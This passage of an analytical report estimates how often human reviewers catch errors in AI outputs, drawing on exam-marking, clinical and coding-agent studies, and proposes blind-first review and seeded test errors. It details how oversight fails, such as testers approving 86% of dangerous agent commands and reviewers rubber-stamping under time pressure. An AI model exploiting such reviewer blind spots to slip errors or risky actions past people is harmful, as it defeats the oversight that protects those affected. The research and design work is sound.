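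Anchoring therefore has the same effect as widening the tolerance. In the model, if anchoring halves checkers' disagreements, an organisation could undo the effect by halving the tolerance. This would work less well in practice, because anchoring doesn't shrink every disagreement by the same fraction. In the GCSE English re-marking experiment, 36% of the sighted marks were identical to the originals, so even the narrowest tolerance would not have flagged them.

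The results also depend heavily on σ. In GCSE mathematics, where examiners' marks scattered around the principal examiner's by about 0.8 marks out of 40, a tolerance of 1 mark would be reasonable. Even a checker who kept only a third of her disagreement would then catch 89% of 4-mark errors.

### Testing the model on the English marks

The value of 4 for σ comes from the blind marks in the English experiment. The differences between the senior examiners' marks and the original marks had a standard deviation of 6.2 marks. Both groups of examiners contributed to this scatter. If they were equally inconsistent, each had a scatter of 6.2 ÷ √2, or 4.4 marks. The same calculation for the assistant examiners gives 4.1.

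The model underestimates how often sighted marks in the same experiment differed widely from the original. An examiner who keeps a third of her disagreement ends up more than 4 marks from the original only if she would have been more than 12 marks away blind. If both markers have a scatter of 4 marks, sighted marks should be more than 4 marks from the original on about 3% of scripts, or about 5% after allowing for whole marks and the senior examiners' greater generosity, but the actual figure was 11.5%.

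A rough correction is possible because 11% of the senior examiners' blind marks were more than 10 marks from the original. If only the largest disagreements remained, an examiner needed a blind disagreement of about 10 marks rather than 12 to end up outside the tolerance. The catch rate for an 8-mark error would then be about 31% instead of 16%.

For a checker of English essays who can see the original mark, a catch rate of 30% to 50% for an 8-mark error seems more realistic than 16%. The 50% figure assumes that seeing the mark halves her disagreement with it, as in Murphy's experiment.

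The share of their disagreement that reviewers keep seems to carry over to AI work reasonably well. The teachers in Goulas and colleagues' study kept between 36% and 54% of their apparent disagreement with a wrong mark. The evaluators in the Ghanaian hiring trial, who recorded their own grade first, kept about three quarters. In the model, keeping three quarters would give a catch rate of 75% for an 8-mark error and a false alarm rate of 18%.

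### Comparing the model with tests on AI work

Experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of planted errors overall and flagged 10% of correct ratings, which is close to what the model predicts for a checker who keeps half of her disagreement. But the model is wrong about the largest errors. The experts' blind ratings of the same item typically had a standard deviation of about 1 point on the five-point scale. With σ = 1 and a threshold chosen to match the 29% of 2-point errors the experts caught, the model predicts the following.

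| Size of the planted error | Predicted catch rate | Actual catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% (matched) | 29% |
| 3 points | 67% | 41% |
| 4 points | 93% | 55% |

The experts missed nearly half of the 4-point errors, the largest possible on this scale. Inconsistent judgement can't easily explain that. A lack of specialist knowledge can't either, because the researchers had left out errors that people could not verify from the video. Some experts may not have gone back to the video to check. In the model, the checker forms her own view of every output, so the model overestimates the catch rate when a real checker doesn't.

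A test on doctors helps separate errors a checker could have recognised from those she couldn't. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors to answer 16 dermatology questions each. For each question, the doctors gave their own answer, saw an AI's answer with its sources, and could then change theirs. The researchers did not plant the AI's errors.

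The published counts imply that the AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 cases.

| The doctor's own answer | Cases where the AI was wrong | Doctor's final answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 48 | 31 (65%) |
| Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| All | 92 | 31 (34%) |

When the AI was wrong, the doctors kept a right initial answer about two thirds of the time and never corrected a wrong one. They may still have suspected an AI error in some of the cases they got wrong, so 34% is a minimum for the share of errors they noticed. They also gave a wrong final answer in 67 of the 644 cases where the AI was right, a false alarm rate of 10%. Seeing the AI's answers raised the doctors' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, but copying the AI every time would have raised it to 87.5%.

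The AI's sources strongly influenced the doctors. Doctors who had started with the right answer kept it in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported the AI's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. Doctors who had already changed their minds may have been more inclined to see support in a source, so the difference may overstate the sources' effect. Even so, a relevant-looking citation may make a reviewer feel that she has checked an answer when she hasn't.

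Other results are mostly in the same range. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found that clinicians were right 40% of the time when an AI's suggested diagnosis was wrong and 62.5% of the time when it was right. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that moderately experienced radiologists in Dratsch's mammogram experiment chose the right category in 24.8% of cases with a wrong suggestion.

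*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists seem to have done better. They saw a wrong AI prediction in 120 of 5,264 observations. Of those 120, 12 (10%, or 0.2% of all observations) met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. The pathologists did not necessarily catch the AI's error in the other 108, because these may include errors they would have made without the AI.

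The lowest figures come from real work. In three experiments reported in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person working with a team of AI agents detected 12%, 12% and 26% of some agents' errors. However, the agents caught many errors themselves, so the person may not have had a chance to catch some of those. The agents also caught the person's mistakes, including a wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten.

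In most of the direct tests, checkers caught between 20% and 60% of errors, and the corrected estimate from the English marks is within that range. I don't think this strongly confirms the model, because the tests measure different things and the range is wide. But they do suggest that a catch rate of 90% or more is unusual when the checker has to use judgement.

### From caught errors to corrected errors

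The catch rate covers only the middle steps of a check. The share of all errors that sign-off corrects also depends on selection and on what happens to the checker's objections:

share selected × share caught × share acted on

Suppose a person reviews a random 10% of outputs and catches half of the errors in them, and the organisation corrects 80% of the errors she catches. This review corrects 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.80, or 4%, of all errors. If she reviewed every output with the same care, it would correct 40%.

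The 80% is an assumption. *EduPanel* measured only what its experts noticed. The doctors in Chanda's study kept 65% of their right answers when the AI disagreed, but some of those who switched may have been persuaded by the AI rather than reluctant to object. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on American food-assistance payments, also assumes 80%, but in that simulation an AI flags the errors and people correct them.

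The simulation also varied each step from 60% to 100%. When people reviewed only the cases the AI had flagged, raising the share of flagged errors they corrected increased the number of jurisdictions reaching the target from 17 to 21. Raising the share of errors the AI flagged had the same effect. An organisation that ignores a fifth of its reviewers' valid objections loses as many corrections as one whose reviewers miss a fifth of the errors they now catch.

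### What false alarms cost

Suppose an AI produces 10,000 outputs and 1% of them are wrong. A person reviews them all, catches 50% of the errors, and wrongly flags 5% of the correct outputs.

| | Outputs | Flagged | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Right | 9,900 | 495 | 9,405 |
| Total | 10,000 | 545 | 9,455 |

She finds 50 errors among about 545 flags, so only one flag in eleven is justified. If somebody needed ten minutes to settle each flag, the organisation would spend about 91 hours on them, or nearly two hours for every error found. (The ten minutes is illustrative.)

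In the model, the blind checker would find 84 of the 100 errors but raise more than 3,200 flags. The checker who kept a third of her disagreement would find 16 errors and raise about 46 flags. An organisation could easily prefer the second checker, because more than a third of her flags are justified and she creates little extra work, even though she misses 84 errors.

False alarms also become a bigger problem as the AI improves. If only 0.1% of the outputs were wrong, the checker with a 50% catch rate would find 5 errors among about 505 flags. Her colleagues would see 100 false alarms for each real error, and they might stop taking her objections seriously and act on a smaller share of them.

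A false alarm rate measured in a trial may understate the rate in real work. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested AI systems that look for missing facts in medical notes. One system flagged 6.2% of the complete notes in a purpose-built test, but 44.2% of real notes in which an earlier investigation had found nothing wrong. Some of those flags may have been justified, because real notes often leave something out. Human reviewers could also raise more false alarms when they move from test cases with one deliberate error to ordinary work with many small imperfections.

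### Estimates for three kinds of error

Catch rates differ greatly between kinds of error, so the table gives a separate range for each. It assumes that the organisation acts on 80% of the errors its reviewers catch.

| Kind of error | Share caught when a person reviews every output | Basis for the catch rate | Share corrected with full review | Share corrected with a 10% sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
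| Clear factual error, such as a wrong refund amount | 25–90% | Measured, mostly in medical work | 20–72% | 2–7% |
| Judgement error, such as an essay marked 8 marks too low | 20–60% | Measured in tests on AI work, and inferred from exam marking | 16–48% | 2–5% |
| Subtle error beyond the checker's skill | 0–10% | Inferred from the dermatology test | 0–8% | 0–1% |

The range for clear factual errors is wide because reviewers don't always compare the output with its source. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in which doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the objective errors. At the high end, human review removed nearly 90% of the clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition. A reviewer who looks up every refund amount should be near the top of the range, while one who only checks whether the letter sounds right may be near the bottom.

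An omission from an otherwise complete letter can belong in any of the three rows, depending on whether the reviewer has the source and knows what should be there. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which discusses AI in legal work, notes that a lawyer can look up an invented citation but can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research. In the experiment with doctors, though, omissions were no harder to catch than objective errors. Fox and colleagues also cite a study in which clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions, and another in which radiologists found between 42% and 92% of missing words. The missing words were easier to notice because the text itself showed that something was wrong.

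The range for judgement errors covers most of the direct tests but not the best results, such as the senior radiology trainees' 89%. Several tests measured how often the final answer was right, which already includes the decision to overrule the AI. Multiplying those results by 80% counts that step twice, so the 16% at the bottom of the range for corrections may be slightly too low.

The estimate for errors beyond the checker's skill relies mainly on the 44 dermatology cases in which both the doctor and the AI were wrong. None of these were corrected, which is consistent with a true correction rate of up to about 7% if the cases were independent. The upper limit of 10% allows for a reviewer who senses that something is wrong without knowing what. *EduPanel* describes a biology video that placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation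 as essentially correct when they marked blind, but the AI spotted the mistake. If an AI had written the script, none of these experts would have caught the error at sign-off.

An overall estimate requires a guess about how common each kind of error is. If 40% of errors are clear factual ones, 40% are errors of judgement and 20% are beyond the checker's skill, a checker who reviews every output catches 18% to 62% of all errors, with a midpoint of 40%. Some of the checker's objections are never acted on, so sign-off corrects 14% to 50% of errors, or about a third at the midpoint. If the checker reviews only a 10% sample of outputs, sign-off corrects 1% to 5%.

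The lower half of these ranges is probably the better guide to routine work. People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. The AI was wrong in one in eight cases in the dermatology test and even more often in the mammogram experiment, but many organisations use systems that are wrong much less often.

The mix of errors will also change as AI improves. Better models may make fewer obvious mistakes. If half of the remaining errors are beyond the reviewer's skill, 30% are judgement errors and 20% are clear factual errors, the overall catch rate falls to between 11% and 41%, even if the reviewer is just as careful.

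## When review becomes rubber-stamping

The estimates so far assume that reviewers are trying to find errors. In some organisations, reviewers have no time to look or find it easier to stay silent than to object, so their approval may become a rubber stamp.

### A test for rubber-stamping

A high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is rubber-stamping, because the outputs may be good. A better test is whether her approval rate would fall if the outputs got worse. The rate depends on how often she flags wrong and right outputs:

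approval rate = 1 − false alarm rate − error rate × (catch rate − false alarm rate)

If her catch rate equals her false alarm rate, the last term is zero, and she approves the same share of outputs no matter how many are wrong. The table compares three invented reviewers who each approve 97% of an AI's outputs when 3% are wrong.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Approval rate when 3% are wrong | Approval rate when 20% are wrong |
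|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 0.3% | 97% | 82% |
| Hurried | 30% | 2.2% | 97% | 92% |
| Rubber-stamping | 3% | 3% | 97% | 97% |

The third reviewer still rejects 3% of outputs, so a few rejections in the log don't show that someone is reading carefully. A reviewer can also check for some kinds of error but not others. For example, they might reject any letter in the wrong language but approve a letter whatever the refund amount.

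### Permission prompts for AI agents

Claude Code, an AI programming tool, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. The company suspects many people approve by reflex. But most of the commands are probably safe, so any of the three reviewers in the table could have had this approval rate.

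Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. One permission prompt in each session contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it.

Real users reject about 3% of ordinary prompts. If the testers did the same, they were only about 11 percentage points more likely to reject a dangerous command than an ordinary one. Even if one prompt in ten became dangerous, the approval rate would fall only from 97% to about 96%, so a manager reading the log would struggle to tell that the testers were not quite rubber-stamping.

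Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, barely above their rejection rate for ordinary prompts. Tiredness and habit may explain the drop, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may take more care when their own files are at risk. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product, an automated check called auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for auto mode in this experiment, so the 89% is hard to judge. But the testers blocked only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through, so adding their judgement to the automated check would have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943.

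Users are much more critical of plans than of permission prompts, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan gives them something to have an opinion about, and plans presumably come up less often. The 39% isn't a catch rate either, because some of these rejections are probably changes of mind rather than caught errors.

Many users have stopped reviewing some commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts turned off, and 62% of users have at some point turned them off or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands.

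### Too little time, and pressure to be fast

The American health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to check whether the diagnosis on a claim was one that Cigna accepted for the test or procedure. If it wasn't, the system marked the claim for denial and one of Cigna's doctors signed off the denial. PxDx is a simple matching system, not a modern AI model, but the doctor was in the same position as someone who signs off AI output.

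In 2023, ProPublica reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes per claim. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average speed.

Former Cigna doctors said they signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. If so, the process fails the test, because a patient's medical history could not affect the decision of a doctor who never saw it. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings.

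Having enough time does not guarantee an independent review. Senior examiners moved towards the first mark even when they worked no faster than they did without seeing it. Time is more useful as a minimum requirement, because it can rule out reviews too short for anyone to have read the material, such as 1.2 seconds for a medical file.

Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases each had cleared. A doctor who opened the files would have looked slow. ProPublica doesn't report whether pay or promotion depended on these numbers, so it is hard to know how much pressure the scorecard created.

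Setting reviewers a target for agreement with the AI could do similar damage. Examiners can't see the definitive marks that exam boards judge them against, but a reviewer can see the AI's output, so she can get a perfect score by approving everything.

### When objecting takes more effort than approving

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends immigration actions to officials. The campaign group Privacy International obtained internal documents about the tool through freedom of information requests. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejected recommendation than an accepted one.

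Suppose an official needs five seconds to accept a recommendation and three minutes to reject one and write down why. If she doubts 20 recommendations in a day, she can accept them all in under two minutes or spend an hour rejecting them. An official with a backlog may decide that many of her doubts aren't worth the time.

The Home Office disputes that people play only a token part. In a case before the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, the department said a member of staff considers each recommendation and there are no targets for acceptances or rejections. Computer Weekly reports that Privacy International complained in August 2025 about "design nudges" that encourage officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny.

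The documents show that accepting a recommendation is easier than rejecting one, but not how many wrong recommendations officials accept as a result. To find out, the Home Office could require a random half of its officials to give reasons for acceptances as well as rejections, and compare the two groups. Written reasons help managers discover what a tool gets wrong, but requiring them only for rejections makes accepting easier.

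### Unclear responsibility and little feedback

Invented references should be among the easiest AI errors to catch, since anyone can look them up. Bove (2026), in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*, reports that Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and found more than 4,000 fabricated references in nearly 3,000 of them. The proportion of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Not all the fabricated references came from AI, but the increase became much steeper in 2024, after AI tools had spread among researchers.

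These papers had typically got past several authors, an editor and peer reviewers. Each of these people could have assumed that someone else had checked the references, but the audit can't show whether any of them made that assumption. A partial check would miss most of the fakes, because the affected papers usually had only one or two among several dozen references. If one of forty references is fake, an author who looks up five at random has a one-in-eight chance of finding it. The audit can't give a catch rate, because nobody knows how many invented references authors removed before publication.

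The ICO found more direct evidence of confusion about who makes a decision when it spoke to 30 employers about their use of automated tools in recruitment. According to Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the ICO concluded that many employers who use such tools are probably relying on decisions made without meaningful human involvement and don't realise it. Nobody checks the software's decisions if managers think a recruiter is making them and the recruiter thinks the software has already made them.

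People who miss errors often never find out. At the time of the audit, journals had not retracted 98.4% of the papers with fabricated references. Some authors may have heard in other ways, but many probably still don't know. Topaz started the audit after a journal queried a reference in one of his own papers and he discovered that an AI tool had invented it.

Lawyers are more likely to hear about such mistakes, because their opponents have a reason to look up their citations. Even so, the number of cases keeps growing. Bove cites the legal analyst Damien Charlotin, who has catalogued 1,459 legal decisions involving inaccurate AI-generated material and now finds about five a day, up from two or three a month. More lawyers are using AI, so embarrassment may still have some effect, but it clearly hasn't been enough to stop the problem.

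### Deference to the first marker

The evidence is weaker that people rubber-stamp an AI because they see it as an expert. The Greek teachers, on average, rated the AI as less able than a colleague, and the Danish doctors trusted an AI less than an equally accurate test.

An AI can earn a reputation, though. Most organisations introduce an AI with a run of good outputs, much as Dratsch's mammogram experiment did, because they would be unlikely to adopt one that performed badly from the start. Some deference to a good first marker is sensible, and it becomes rubber-stamping only if the reviewer would defer regardless of the output.

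### What followed the insurance denials

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their insurance plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors did decide. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this reading in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). It said that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan. The court added that, on the patients' account, doctors spent 1.2 seconds on a request, which was too little time even to oversee the algorithm.

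At this stage, a court has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the order does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. The court also accepted Cigna's evidence that PxDx had not reviewed the claims of three of the plaintiffs, so those three could not sue over its use. According to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed in August, the two sides were still questioning witnesses, and the existing schedule put the trial in November 2027.

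The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) counts four states that passed restrictions on AI denials in health insurance in 2025, and RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists seven more that set rules in 2026. Georgia will require a licensed health care provider to review and approve each denial. Arizona's law goes further, according to the American Medical Association, by requiring a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Arizona's requirement is closer to the test for rubber-stamping, since an independent judgement must be able to differ from the algorithm's.

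Colorado will also require periodic accuracy audits of AI tools, and Washington requires annual reports on denials made with the help of AI. Neither requirement shows how often clinicians catch a wrong recommendation. An audit measures the tool's accuracy, and a high number of denials could mean that many claims were unjustified.

### What European and British rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those that evaluate students' learning. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training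 and authority. An amendment has postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

EU data protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Adding a person at the end of the process does not necessarily exempt a decision from this rule. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

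The UK relaxed its version of the rule on 5 February 2026, and the law now allows solely automated decisions with safeguards instead of generally prohibiting them (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). For law enforcement, the Data Protection Act 2018 now defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement" (*Automated individual decision-making*). According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the ICO's March 2026 draft guidance does not count rubber-stamping as meaningful involvement and requires a reviewer to have real authority, understand the basis of the output and be able to challenge or override it. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) notes evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

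Ofqual told exam boards in September 2023 that using AI as the sole marker of students' work would break its rules (Ofqual, 2024), partly because the rules require human judgement in marking decisions. It was also concerned about bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. According to Williamson, how much human involvement would be enough is a key question that regulators have yet to answer.

The table sets out what each set of rules demands of the reviewer.

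| Rules | What they demand of the reviewer |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The competence, training, authority and practical means to oversee and override the system |
| UK data protection law, as interpreted in the ICO's draft guidance | Real authority, an understanding of the output, and the ability to change the decision |
| Ofqual's rule on marking | Human judgement in deciding the mark |
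| Arizona's insurance law | Individual review and independent medical judgement |

None of these rules requires anyone to measure the reviewer's catch rate. They mostly concern whether she can object, which is necessary but doesn't show that she would. Every tester in Anthropic's experiment could have rejected the dangerous command with a click, but 86% did not. An organisation could still measure the catch rate, which would be better evidence than a job description that its oversight is effective or meaningful.

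### The case for light review

Even a cursory review may make a person accountable, discourage careless work, and give people who are unhappy with a decision someone to appeal to, but a signature alone doesn't guarantee any of these benefits.

The Cigna case offers some support for accountability. The plans promised that a doctor would decide, which gave patients grounds to sue when they believed no doctor had. But the trial is planned for more than five years after the denials in early 2022. Accountability can also fall on the wrong person. If an employer gives a reviewer a few seconds per case, she may take the blame for errors she had no real chance of finding.

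The prospect of review deters careless work best when people are doing the work. Teachers in 2021 may have graded more carefully because they knew that an exam board might ask for their evidence. An AI that drafts refund letters has no job to lose, so the presence of a reviewer is unlikely to improve its drafts. The managers and suppliers responsible for the AI do have something to lose, but only if the review finds enough errors to worry them and somebody reports those errors to them.

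Appeals correct some errors. One of the patients in ProPublica's report, himself a doctor, appealed against Cigna's refusal to pay for a $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal against a PxDx denial. If 30,000 of the 300,000 denials had been wrong, and patients had appealed against 5% of those, only 1,500 of the errors would have reached an appeal. Patients with a strong case may appeal more often. Even so, an insurer can offer appeals without having a doctor sign the original denial.

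A token review can weaken people's right to appeal. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the ICO's description of the new British rules as "a right of challenge with safeguards". The safeguards apply when a decision is solely automated. If an employer wrongly believes a recruiter's quick approval counts as meaningful involvement, it may not tell rejected applicants they can challenge the decision. The ICO's findings on recruitment suggest this is a real risk.

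Light review can still be worthwhile when each check is quick and an error would do serious damage. Suppose one permission prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, and each prompt takes two seconds to read and answer. At the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, users would catch one dangerous command for roughly every 41 hours they spent on prompts. That would be a good use of time if the command would have deleted a company's main database and no better check was available. But about six out of seven dangerous commands would still get through.

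## Review designs that keep the check independent

Checkers can rubber-stamp AI outputs because they can approve them without forming their own view, and because nobody finds out when they do. An organisation can make checkers commit to a view before they see the AI's answer, and it can test them with outputs that contain known errors.

### Judge first, then see

In this design, the person checking a refund letter gets the customer's file but not the letter. She works out the refund and enters the amount, and the software locks her entry before showing her the AI's letter. If the two amounts differ by more than a set tolerance, the software sends the case to a second person, even if she now agrees with the AI.

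Locking the first answer matters because people move towards an AI's answer even after giving their own. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then after seeing an AI's estimate. In their final answers, they gave their own first estimate only slightly more weight than the AI's, and the AI's influence seemed to grow under time pressure. Keeping only the final answers would have hidden much of their disagreement with the AI.

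According to the research that *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews, committing to a judgement before seeing the AI's answer reduces overreliance more reliably than reading an explanation of that answer. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations helped only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task. But three interventions meant to make people think before accepting an AI's advice failed in a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

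The experts in *EduPanel* rated each video before seeing the AI's ratings, and the researchers had told them to "verify, don't copy", but they flagged only 44% of the planted errors. They flagged errors by saying how far they agreed with the AI, and no rule automatically flagged gaps between their earlier ratings and the AI's. Those earlier ratings had a standard deviation of about 1 point. If the experts' errors followed a bell curve, a rule that flagged every gap of 2 points or more would have caught about 70% of the 2-point errors and over 90% of the larger ones, compared with the 29% and about half that the experts flagged. The rule would also have flagged about a fifth of the correct ratings, twice as many as the experts did. The ratings are public, so anyone could test these estimates.

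A hurried checker can defeat the design by entering a careless first answer before seeing the AI's. In the Ghanaian hiring trial, evaluators spent less time on their first reading when they knew an AI grade would follow. An organisation can discourage this by withholding the AI's answer in some cases, and by scoring checkers' first answers on cases it has already settled.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that in earlier experiments, stricter versions of such systems led to better decisions but were harder to use, and that too much friction can overload people. The extra time they take depends on the task. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), a review of an AI-made advert took a median of 2.9 minutes when AI judges' findings were hidden and 4.1 minutes when reviewers could see them. The two groups were different people,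 so this doesn't show that hiding the findings saved time, but reading an AI's comments also takes time.

When an output is long, such as a twenty-page report, it is impractical for the checker to write a full version for comparison. The checker can instead note a few essentials before opening the document, such as the amount due, the rule that applies and any fact the report must mention.

### Two blind checkers and a way to settle differences

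The most accurate process in Ofqual's 2015 experiment was two blind re-marks followed by a discussion. Ofqual gave each pair of examiners a file that showed both sets of marks and highlighted the questions they disagreed on. The examiners then discussed those questions by phone and recorded the marks they agreed on.

Averaging the two marks would have been quicker, but it can preserve an error that a conversation would remove. If one examiner gives our essay 22 because she missed a page and another gives it 30, the average is 26 and nobody learns that she missed a page. The problem is even clearer with refunds. If one checker says £40 and another says £400, the average of £220 is almost certainly wrong.

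Averaging two marks makes sense when both are legitimate, but not when one results from a lapse of attention or a breach of procedure. Ofqual's *Opportunities for improving quality of marking* counts such lapses and breaches as errors. Checkers therefore need to find out why they disagree before deciding how to combine their answers.

Researchers disagreed about the value of averaging two examiners' marks. Ofqual cites a 2010 paper in which Gray called the outcome "entirely unpredictable" for any script where one or both examiners were inconsistent. In the same year, Bramley calculated that double marking was at least as good as single marking, though the gains were smaller than one might expect. Both can be right, because averaging can improve marks overall and still produce a bad mark for a particular script. In 1983, Cresswell showed that simply adding two marks rarely gives the most reliable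 total, and proposed weighting them instead.

Exam boards that double-mark a sample of answers during live marking use one of two rules, according to Rhead and colleagues. Either the second examiner is always senior and her mark stands, or the student gets the higher mark unless the two marks differ by more than a set tolerance. The second rule is slightly generous. If each examiner has a scatter of 3 marks and the tolerance is 3, it adds about 0.7 marks on average to scripts where the two marks are within tolerance. An organisation could deliberately choose a similar rule for benefit claims, but it should know that the rule would favour claimants.

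Discussion can also fail, because a junior checker may defer to a senior one and some people won't admit a mistake. The alternative is to have a third judge mark the essay blind. If she gives it 29, the middle of the three marks is 29, while their average is 27. Using the middle mark keeps one bad error from lowering the result so much.

The number of scripts that need a third judge depends on how consistent the checkers are. With a tolerance of 4 marks, two checkers who each have a scatter of 1 mark would send about one script in 200 to the third judge, while two with a scatter of 3 marks would send about one in three. Ofqual estimated that double marking every exam would roughly double what boards pay examiners, and boards already struggle to recruit enough of them. Fearnley found that random pairs did as well as pairs chosen on past performance, so boards don't need to match pairs carefully.

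Sign-off can take less staff time because the AI has already supplied one of the two judgements. One person judges the file without seeing the AI's answer, and a second person reviews it only if the first disagrees with the AI. The second person should read the file before seeing either answer, and the software should not reveal which answer came from the AI.

### Putting known errors in the queue

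Seeding tests the checker during her ordinary work. Exam boards do it as follows:

1. Before marking begins, senior examiners mark a small number of answers, alone or together, and set a definitive mark for each. *Which is better one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers* describes this stage.
2. The software places these seed items in each examiner's queue at random intervals. They typically make up about 5% of the work.
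3. The examiner marks each seed item without knowing that it is one.
4. The software compares her mark with the definitive mark, which is the one the student receives.
5. If she is within tolerance, she carries on. If not, the board may give her guidance, retrain her or stop her marking.

Dickens, in *Inside the exams factory*, reports that an examiner who strays too far cannot mark again until she has retrained.

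To test the people who sign off AI outputs, an organisation can take outputs it has already verified, plant errors in some and leave the rest unchanged. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) recommends recording false alarms as well as misses. The software must also stop every test item before it takes effect, or a customer could receive a letter with a deliberately wrong refund.

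If a checker catches 20 of 40 planted errors, the calculation is

catch rate = 20 ÷ 40 = 50%

standard error = √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 40) = 0.079

95% confidence interval = 0.50 ± 1.96 × 0.079, or 35% to 65%

So 40 planted errors are too few to distinguish a checker who catches about a third of errors from one who catches nearly two thirds. Halving the width of the interval would take 160 planted errors. If a checker reviews 100 outputs a day, 5% of them are seed items and half of those contain errors, she will need about 16 working days to see 40. The formula also fails near 0% and 100%. If she caught all 40, it would give an interval of zero width, although her true catch rate could be as low as 91%.

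The catch rate can also be used to estimate how many errors the checker missed. If she found 60 genuine errors during the same period and her catch rate is half, there were about 120 errors and she missed about 60. Across the interval above, the estimate of missed errors ranges from 32 to 111.

A low catch rate may reflect poor judgement or just reluctance to object. Gan and Gan separate the two with a measure from signal detection theory:

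d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A checker who catches 50% of errors with a false alarm rate of 5% has a d′ of about 1.6, and so does one who catches 70% with a false alarm rate of 13%. They are equally good at telling right from wrong outputs, but the second flags outputs more readily. The first may therefore need encouragement to flag more rather than more training. With 100 wrong and 100 correct cases, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25, so small differences between checkers may be due to chance.

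Organisations should not suspend a checker for a single miss, because even one who catches 80% of errors will miss at least one in a set of five about two thirds of the time. A fairer rule might be to suspend anyone who catches fewer than 10 of their last 20 planted errors. Each time it is applied, this rule would suspend fewer than one in 1,000 checkers with a true catch rate of 80%, but 95% of those with a true catch rate of only 30%.

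### Seeds that are too easy to find

Planted errors can make a check look much better than it is. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automated checks on an AI that answers questions by querying a database. Checks based on fixed rules stopped every planted error of the kind they were built for, and those that used an AI judge stopped 70% to 90%. But the system stopped only 43.7% of the wrong answers the AI had actually produced. Human reviewers may show the same gap, because planted errors include only the mistakes someone thought of.

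*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) first planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, based on a list of 62 types. The errors were so basic that AI reviewers handled them easily, and the test could not separate good reviewers from bad. Making it harder required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. In one paper, for example, the test removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The equivalent in a refund letter would be to remove the deadline for an appeal.

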